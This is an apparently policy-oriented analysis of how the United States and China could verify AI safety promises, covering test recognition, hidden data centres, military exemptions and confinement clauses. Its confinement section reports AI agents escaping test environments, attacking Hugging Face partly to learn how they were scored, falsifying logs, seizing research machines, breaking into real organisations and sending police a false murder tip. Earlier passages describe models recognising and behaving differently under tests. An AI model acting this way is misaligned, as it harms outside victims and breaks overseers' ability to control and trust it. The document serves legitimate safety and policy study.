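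Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to allow for this. A model gives each possible next token a score, adds some random noise and picks the token with the highest total. If the owner and the inspector use the same random noise, more than 98 per cent of their tokens match. When they differ, the inspector measures the gap:

d = (total for the inspector's token) − (total for the owner's token)

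Both totals come from the inspector's copy, so d is zero when the tokens match. Rounding differences usually produce small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones. The inspector averages d over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest machines.

One method distinguished a full model from a compressed version almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. A second method, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. But the tests used open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones, and small changes were harder to detect when the owner and the inspector used different types of chip, as they often would if one were American and the other Chinese.

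Inspectors can similarly check training by repeating random segments of it, although a dishonest developer might invent records that pass. In either case, whoever runs the inspector's copy needs the secret weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. Such proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

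Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster inside two layers of security. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, so the owner could not rig the results. The owner would control the outer room, block radio signals and search people as they left, so only the agreed result would get out. The inspectors could also keep their questions secret, which would matter in a test about biological weapons. Most of these security measures are familiar, but governments would still have to build the clusters and agree on how to run them.

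### Asking the people who did the work

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could set them up sooner than most verification devices. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The papers describing OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and these lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. An employee could reveal a hidden site, a false log or a skipped test. Governments could protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance on the questions inspectors may ask.

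Methods that rely on human witnesses work best when breaking the rules takes many people. A government could weaken them by giving a secret project to a small, loyal team and keeping that team under surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, so that no employee has to risk asking for one. They also warn that human witnesses will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

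### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a safe model for testing and give a different one to its customers or army. To prevent this, inspectors could record a hash of the tested model's weights, then collect random answers from the system in use and check that those weights produced them. Mismatches can happen even without any intent to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies hosting the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 matched the original's use of tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time.

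Matching the weights would not fully verify a claim, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and the tools it can use. Inspectors would have to record these too and repeat the tests after every important change. They would also need samples of real use, which may contain private conversations or military work. A government might allow samples from a public chatbot but would probably refuse to provide any from its intelligence agencies.

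### Models that recognise a test

Even if inspectors have the right model, it may behave differently because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

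Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results show whether models can recognise that they are being tested, not how often they think about it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes research that found internal signs of this recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding test and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. People reading a model's written reasoning can miss such signs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowing about tests may make models behave more safely even when they never mention being tested.

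Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, with this awareness suppressed, became more likely in some cases to misbehave when given the opportunity. An outside evaluator has also declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

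Test recognition is a bigger problem between rivals because a developer could deliberately train a model to behave well when it detects an inspector. Researchers have trained a model to act differently during tests, then made it behave normally by adjusting its internal calculations. Foreign inspectors could try the same adjustment, but they would need deep access to the model. Test recognition therefore raises the minimum transparency needed to verify a claim, which Coe and Vaynman call o_min. To compensate, a secure testing cluster would have to raise the maximum transparency a state can safely allow, o_max, by at least as much.

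### Facilities that nobody declared

These checks apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has identified large facilities that hold about 15 per cent of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

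Some researchers do not think others could rule out the existence of a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively tried to hide it. At the rate used earlier for H100s, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, enough to train many of today's leading models. But intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public evidence suggests, and a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide.

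Tracking new chips from the factory would be easier than searching for old ones. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. Inspectors would also have to enter China's chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's tracking.

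A hidden site undermines some claims more than others. A secret data centre wouldn't make it false for Chinese officials to say that a particular data centre elsewhere has a working off switch, but it could make it false to say that no Chinese AI system can copy itself, since the secret site might hold one that can.

### Which claims these methods suit

Verification methods work best for claims about location, such as "these 50,000 chips are in this building". Inspectors and cameras could confirm that now while revealing fairly few secrets. A model's location is much harder to confirm than a chip's, because a copy of the weights fits on a few storage drives.

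Some claims are about quantity, for example that a cluster spent less than a tenth of its time on training. Power readings, network records and repeated samples could support such a claim within a margin of error. Most of the equipment for this is still unfinished or untested against a state determined to cheat. A state could also hide small amounts of forbidden work within the margin of error.

It is easier for inspectors to confirm that something happened than that it never did. They can watch an emergency shutdown, or check that a developer tested a model before releasing it. To confirm that a model has never copied itself, they would need complete records, and they would depend heavily on employees to report anything missing from them.

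Claims about what a model would do in some future situation are the hardest to confirm. Tests in a secure cluster provide some evidence, but it is weaker because the model may recognize that it is being tested and may be retrained afterward. Where possible, rivals should therefore replace such claims with claims about a location, a quantity or an event. "Our operators cut the power to this cluster on Tuesday while your inspectors watched" is much easier to confirm than "our model would never resist being switched off", although it is a weaker claim.

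## Whether safety can be kept apart from military advantage

A state may refuse even an easily checked promise if keeping it would weaken its armed forces. Kelly and colleagues wrote that making common cause on runaway AI is "not a concession", but that is true only if a well-controlled system is about as useful in war as a poorly controlled one.

Rival states can share an interest in a safety property only if it leaves military strength roughly unchanged. A state will not want its own systems to have a property that makes them less useful in war, and it will not want its rival's systems to have one that makes them more useful.

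### How safety and military power mix

Some safety techniques also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches them to follow instructions. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times its size.

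RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a less direct example. Researchers study how models work internally mainly to find out whether the models are safe, but a few of their discoveries have led to more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

RAND also worries that sharing safety methods, the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, would help Chinese organisations move faster with AI. Commanders are more willing to use AI they can control, so a somewhat safer system might go into weapons sooner while still unreliable enough to start a crisis. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but thinks a lead of a few months could still matter.

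Tests can also spread dangerous knowledge about biological weapons and other subjects. For example, a developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model, by running the test thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

Human supervision can slow a weapon's response in combat. A missile flying just above the sea at a kilometre a second may come into a ship's view only 30 kilometres away. The crew then has 30 seconds to stop it, and an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a shot uses a third of that time. Navies therefore let some defences, such as the American Phalanx gun, fire at incoming missiles automatically. Supervising a distant drone also requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

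### Safety research that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of joint research by the risks they would create:

| Area of joint research | Advances AI in general | Strengthens the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
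| Verification methods | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident. They are the easiest to keep apart from military advantage because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Washington and Beijing will need such a definition for their incident channel to work. Governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, so the talks could still become political.

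Research on verification is fairly safe because rival states can decide beforehand which facts to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. The main danger is that one state might hide a flaw in a jointly designed device and later exploit that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

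Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers provided for safety experiments can also be used to train models for harmful purposes. Joint evaluations can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in either area. Rivals could test models for false or biased answers without discussing weapons, or compare the systems that monitor models instead of the models themselves.

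The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not weigh the risks against the benefits. The ratings apply to joint research, which many safety promises would not require. China could promise to keep an off switch in every data centre without American engineers explaining how to build one. Spillovers matter most when a rival cannot keep its promise without technical help, as American officials feared with Soviet nuclear weapons.

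### Locks on nuclear warheads

In the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied bases. American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without the right code, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that destroyed both countries.

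The United States therefore shared basic designs with Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Later locks were part of the warhead's internal electronics, so a full explanation could have revealed how the warhead worked.

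The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with China or Pakistan, although after the attacks of September 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons readier to fire. Pakistani officials suspected that American-made locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues fear similar flaws in verification devices.

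RAND also attributes the difference to personal contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, whereas the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American and Chinese scientists worked together on other nuclear subjects. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to all of them and was eager to learn, while the United States was far ahead. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. AI rivals are more evenly matched than the United States and China were in nuclear science, so the leader has more reason to fear that a shared idea will close the gap.

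A locked weapon works normally once someone enters the code, but some officers may have thought even the delay of entering it was too long. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a safeguard that engineers could explain without discussing the model it protects, such as an emergency power cut-off for a data centre. A training method that makes a model obey its operators would be harder to share, because it might also help make the model useful.

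### Rules for ships at sea

Two rivals can also agree on how their forces behave without limiting the forces themselves. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, staged mock attacks and sometimes collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two governments told their captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints.

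Neither navy gave up a ship or a weapon. The Americans even rejected a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between ships, which would have made surveillance harder. Checking compliance required no inspectors, because the crew of the threatened ship saw any breach. The agreement did not end every confrontation (Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988), but it outlasted the Soviet Union.

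The United States and China signed similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. In September 2026 their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reports. Rules like these could cover AI-piloted drones, because a pilot can see that a drone has come too close without knowing anything about its software.

### Promises about how a state will use AI

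Safe behaviour at sea does not prevent a government from starting a war later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much bigger promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They think such a promise might help to prevent a war, because a rival that expected the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage might otherwise attack before that happened.

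A simple calculation shows why the rival might not believe the promise. Suppose a state spends s now to show good faith, would lose c by breaking its promise later, and would gain g from breaking it. Its results are:

keeping the promise: −s

breaking the promise: g − c − s

The state does better by breaking the promise whenever g is greater than c. The money already spent, s, doesn't affect this choice because it is gone either way. An aggressive state would therefore also be willing to spend it to look harmless until it was strong enough to attack.

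Patell and Guest describe two further problems. Powerful AI could make the gain from breaking an agreement (g) enormous and the cost (c) small, since a dominant country might no longer care much about its reputation or about fines that look large today. The country's intentions could also change, either because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance changes what the current leaders want.

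A state's promise to prevent AI accidents is easier to believe than a promise of restraint. Even a dominant state would have a reason to prevent its AI systems from escaping, whereas a promise of restraint matters most when the state has the most to gain by breaking it.

The United States could raise c by keeping many of its AI chips in another country and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a state strong enough to defeat the rival might also be able to take the chips back by force.

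American developers could instead build models that refuse to help with such an attack, whoever asks. Nobody can yet make refusals fully reliable, and a rival would also have to be sure that no secret model existed. Each model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked this restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this could mean deliberately suppressing people's ability to change a model's goals, an ability they might need to correct a dangerous system. A very strong promise about military use could therefore make loss of control more likely.

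Warhead locks are a limited precedent here because, as Patell and Guest point out, they stop an individual, but not the armed forces as a whole, from firing a weapon. More modest steps may still help if rivals are unsure whether AI can provide overwhelming power or whether Washington would abuse it. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike. This might reassure a worried rival enough to keep it from attacking first, though a US attack would still be possible.

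### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 is a much smaller promise about military AI. It would let either country attack the other, as long as a person took part in the decision. In an interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

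These statements differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, so it would apply to a ship's automatic gun. The second covers only major actions, and the third only the moment when a major operation begins. A system that chose its own targets for a week after a general ordered the attack would comply with the third but break the first.

"Involved" is just as vague. An officer could be involved by approving each target, by watching the system and stopping it if necessary, or only by starting it. Even approving each target may mean little, because an officer who has to approve 600 in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each, which is not long enough to check much of what the system reports.

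Nobody has specified what makes an action "major" either. Sinking a ship would presumably count, but officials could disagree about disabling a satellite or breaking into a power company's computers. Many small attacks could also add up to a major one.

Existing policies leave both governments plenty of room to develop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person must approve each shot. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it considered a weapon fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

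The vagueness probably made the understanding easier to accept. Requiring a person to approve every shot would weaken defences against fast missiles. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring a named commander to order any first attack on the other country's territory. It would be clearer than Bessent's wording and would do little to weaken either country's armed forces. But as with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, outsiders would struggle to confirm compliance, because an attack looks much the same whether a person or a machine ordered it.

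There is also no agreed text, since the Chinese readout omits the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until China publishes its own account or the two sides agree on a text, Bessent's remarks are better evidence of what Washington thinks it agreed to than of what Beijing has accepted.

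### Exempting the armed forces

Governments often settle conflicts between safety and military power by exempting their armed forces. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Nuclear inspections have a narrower exemption, which lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from ordinary inspection to fuel submarines. Arms-control specialists worry that a government could use this exemption to hide material for a bomb.

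Whether an exemption would ruin an AI agreement depends on the property. The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate, with the Shenzhen understanding for comparison.

| Candidate | Cost to armed forces | Effect of a military exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Low for planning and office systems, high for cyber agents that attack foreign networks | Serious, because it would leave out systems that could do great damage if they escaped |
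| Shutdownability | Low in data centres, higher for weapons that depend on a radio link | Moderate, because commanders usually want a working off switch anyway |
| No unsanctioned replication | Usually low, because a commander can approve copies in advance | Serious, because military copies could spread as easily as civilian ones |
| No unsanctioned self-improvement | High if waiting for approval slows research | Very serious, because a state could move the research into a military programme |
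| No weapons help to non-state actors | Very low if armed forces may keep their own specialised models | Small, unless somebody leaks or steals an exempt model |
| Secure weights | Low for the owner, but the rival's spies lose a target | Small, because armed forces already have reason to guard their models |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Low for nuclear launches, high for missile defence | Total, because the rule applies only to armed forces |

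The rule against helping with weapons is the easiest safety property to separate from military advantage, because terrorists would normally use models that are open to the public. A laboratory could keep an unrestricted model for defensive research without weakening the rule much if it guarded the model well.

For the other properties, negotiators would have trouble saying which systems were military, because companies that sell AI to the public also supply the armed forces. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Rivals may also reject the distinction between civilian and military systems. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

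A better compromise might exempt military sites from inspection but not from the rule. Each government would still promise that its military systems had off switches, for example, but foreign inspectors would visit only civilian data centres. This could work reasonably well for shutdown, since a commander who loses control of a weapon is among the first people in danger. It would work badly for self-improvement, because a secret military programme might give a state a decisive lead, and its rival would have only the state's word that no such programme existed.

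## Keeping systems inside the developer's infrastructure

Confinement is the promise that a system stays inside its developer's declared infrastructure. Accidents in 2026 tested it more than any other candidate property. The promise needs careful wording because developers sell agents to work on other people's systems. An agent that books a flight sends orders to an airline's computers, and one that repairs a customer's software changes files on the customer's machines. A rule that no AI system may affect anything outside its developer's data centres would ban these agents.

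### Two claims about location and one about permission

Confinement combines three claims:

- Weights: every copy of the model's weights is on machines that the developer has declared.
- Running copies: the model runs only on those machines.
- Actions: whatever the model does to systems elsewhere, somebody with the right to do so has authorised it.

The claims about weights and running copies both concern location. An undeclared running copy violates both claims, because a model cannot run without its weights, but a copied file can sit on a drive for months without running. The claims are worth keeping separate because a running copy is easier to detect: a large model uses a lot of power when it runs, while a drive in a drawer uses none.

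The claim about actions depends on whether the agent had permission for what it did. An agent that logs in to a company's database may be doing work the company hired it for or breaking in, and the two can look the same on the network. An inspector therefore has to know what the agent's instructions were and who had the right to give them. An agent can also leave an ordinary program running on somebody else's computer. Only the claim about actions covers this case, because the program is not a copy of the model.

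### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, on machines it had meant to cut off from the internet. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a colleague from Redwood Research later examined the records on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Agents joined even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

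This made the claim about actions false. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. But the models giving those commands ran on OpenAI's research machines, so an inspector who checked only where the models were might have found nothing wrong.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got out. On 20 July its staff connected the two events and told Hugging Face, and they told the public a day later. They had missed earlier signs. One team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May,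 and on 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, and the ministry had complained on 16 July, OpenAI would have denied responsibility in good faith for four days. Xiao warns that a government short of time and trust could easily mistake such an accident for a deliberate attack.

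The incident also showed how hard it is for a developer to keep track of its own models. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Separately from the Hugging Face attack, agents had taken control of some of OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. None of this put a model outside OpenAI's premises, but a rival could not rely on a register that omits a running model, and agents that control the machines around them may be able to change what those machines report.

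Logs can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Foreign inspectors would therefore need records that the agents could not alter. They would probably also get less help than these investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

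### The other break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the cases, so the incidents contradict only the claim about actions.

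In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the case on 9 September. A rival might not trust a search for Claude's misconduct that relied on Claude. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

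Anthropic also changed its explanation from July, when it treated the cases mainly as operational failures in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September it blamed Claude's recklessness and biased reasoning. When its researchers replayed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. A model's statement that it thought it had permission is therefore poor evidence that it did nothing wrong.

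The instructions were also incomplete, since none of the four prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. If a rival's agent did damage under instructions like these, American and Chinese officials could argue for months about whether it had exceeded its authority.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had not put up a barrier to the internet, so the incident could have breached only the claim about the model's actions.

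Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases in which Claude got round restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In one test, Claude sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

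Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, so the claim about actions was false in those cases. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

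The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show how late a developer may learn that its agents have broken out:

| Case | Time before the developer noticed | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 days | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Up to about three months | Its testing partner and the victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
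| Anthropic, fourth case | About seven months | The victims, and the public on 9 September |
| Anthropic, false police tip | About two months | The White House and the agencies affected, and the public on 9 October |

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents, so American officials will have more to pass on to Beijing through the new incident channel, if they choose to.

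### How strong the walls must be

Newer models are better at breaking into networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a much smaller, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

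The tests made the models' task easier in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. A developer guarding its own model can watch it and cut the power, but the model starts inside the developer's network instead of having to break in.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the internal model that led July's attack was about the same size and got past OpenAI's barriers. That model had extra training in persistence and teamwork, so the two are only loosely comparable, but barriers that failed against it are unlikely to hold the Astra models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The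 AI Security Institute has found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampers with software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

A government should therefore give little weight to a rival's promise that its security software will contain a model. A promise that a cluster is not connected to the internet would be better, since inspectors could look for cables and radio links. But a disconnected cluster cannot serve customers, so most developers would need some way to restrict a connection that stays open.

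### What a traffic limit can confirm

One way is to limit how much data can leave. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The restriction works because weights are very large. The time needed to send a file is:

time in seconds = 8 × (size in bytes) / (limit in bits per second)

Suppose a device on the outgoing cable limits traffic to 10 megabits a second, about the speed of a slow home connection, and the weights take up one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so sending the weights would take 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

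| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| Weights of a small model | 10 gigabytes | 2.2 hours |
| Instructions for one harmful action | 4 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds |

A nine-day transfer time helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet. At this limit, a transfer of a terabyte of weights that began on the first day would have finished almost two days before OpenAI noticed. The developer could respond faster or lower the limit. At 1 megabit a second, the same transfer would take three months.

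A strict limit of 10 megabits a second would suit a research cluster better than a popular service. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so the limit allows about 300,000 tokens a second, enough for some 6,000 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A public chatbot needs far more, and some of the extra traffic could hide stolen data. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a large cluster leaks 40 megabits a second through the choice of words in its output, which is four times the limit.

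A network traffic meter shows how much data left a building but almost nothing about the data's content. If inspectors knew every connection and could trust the meters, a low enough weekly total would confirm that no complete copy of a large model had left over the network that week. The readings would also reveal roughly how busy the cluster was, which a state could probably tolerate.

The meter could not confirm that nobody had carried a drive out of the building, or that a small model had stayed inside. It also would not help confirm the claim about actions, because a few kilobytes of harmful instructions would be undetectable among billions of harmless ones. All the break-ins described above could have happened under a limit strict enough to keep the weights in.

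### Clauses for an agreement

An agreement could state each claim in one sentence and apply it to "covered models", meaning those above some agreed level of computing power or capability. For weights, it might read:

> Each party shall ensure that its developers keep the weights of covered models, including altered or compressed versions, only at sites it has listed with the other party.

For running copies:

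> Each party shall ensure that its developers run covered models only at listed sites and that they stop, within 24 hours, any copy found elsewhere.

And for actions:

> Each party shall ensure that no agent using a covered model enters or alters a computer system without its owner's permission.

The clauses on weights and running copies are fairly precise. Their main drawback is the list of sites, which a rival could use to choose targets for spying and, in a war, for bombing. Satellites already show where the large data centres are, so the new information would be which of them hold the best models.

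Rented cloud computing is only a moderate problem. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the clauses refer to sites rather than the developer's property. But a cloud company may move work between buildings within hours. The developer would have to list every building the model might use, and inspectors would learn less from a list of 60 possible buildings than from a list of four. If some of the buildings were in a third country, its government would also have to admit the inspectors.

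Copies on customers' own servers are harder to verify. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini that can run in a customer's data centre without an internet connection. Such customers include government agencies that would refuse to appear on a list sent to Beijing. Instead of naming customers, the parties could declare how many copies they hold and require hardware that keeps the weights encrypted. Inspectors would then have to trust the kind of security features that researchers have repeatedly broken.

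The location clauses fail completely for open-weight models, because the developer loses track of the weights once it publishes them. If the parties banned publication above a certain capability, China would probably object, since Xi has publicly encouraged open source. If they exempted open models, the clauses would bind mainly the American developers that keep their weights secret. The exemption would also be large. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that by September Chinese models, many of them open, handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many models. The AI Security Institute has found that the gap in hacking ability between the best open-weight models and closed ones has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025, though its data ended before the most recent jumps.

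A compromise would apply the location clauses only until a developer decides to publish:

> Weights of a covered model may leave the listed sites only after a named official of the developer has approved their release and the developer has completed the agreed tests.

This would forbid what both governments have most reason to fear, which is a model leaving the developer's infrastructure without anyone having decided that it should. However, it would not make open models safe.

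The clause on actions would not restrain state hacking. Both governments break into each other's computers, so neither would sign a clause that required the owner's permission. If the clause required only an order from the agent's own government, every official hacking operation would comply.

Keeping a model's weights inside the developer's infrastructure also doesn't settle whether its actions are authorised. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, while Claude's weights stayed inside Anthropic's infrastructure. The hackers had ordered the attacks, but Anthropic had forbidden them and the victims had not agreed to them, so whether the agent was "authorised" depends on whose permission counts.

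The two governments might do better to leave deliberate hacking out and cover only accidents:

> If an agent using a covered model enters a system in the other party's territory and no person ordered it to, the party whose developer ran the agent shall stop it and notify the other party within 72 hours of learning of the entry.

OpenAI would have met that deadline, since it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic would have nearly missed it, because it found its first three cases by 24 July and contacted the victims on 27 July. But the deadline is counted from when a developer learns of a break-in, so it would not bind a developer that never looked for one. The agreement should therefore require developers to search their records at fixed intervals, perhaps every month. Under that rule, Anthropic might have found its January case in February.

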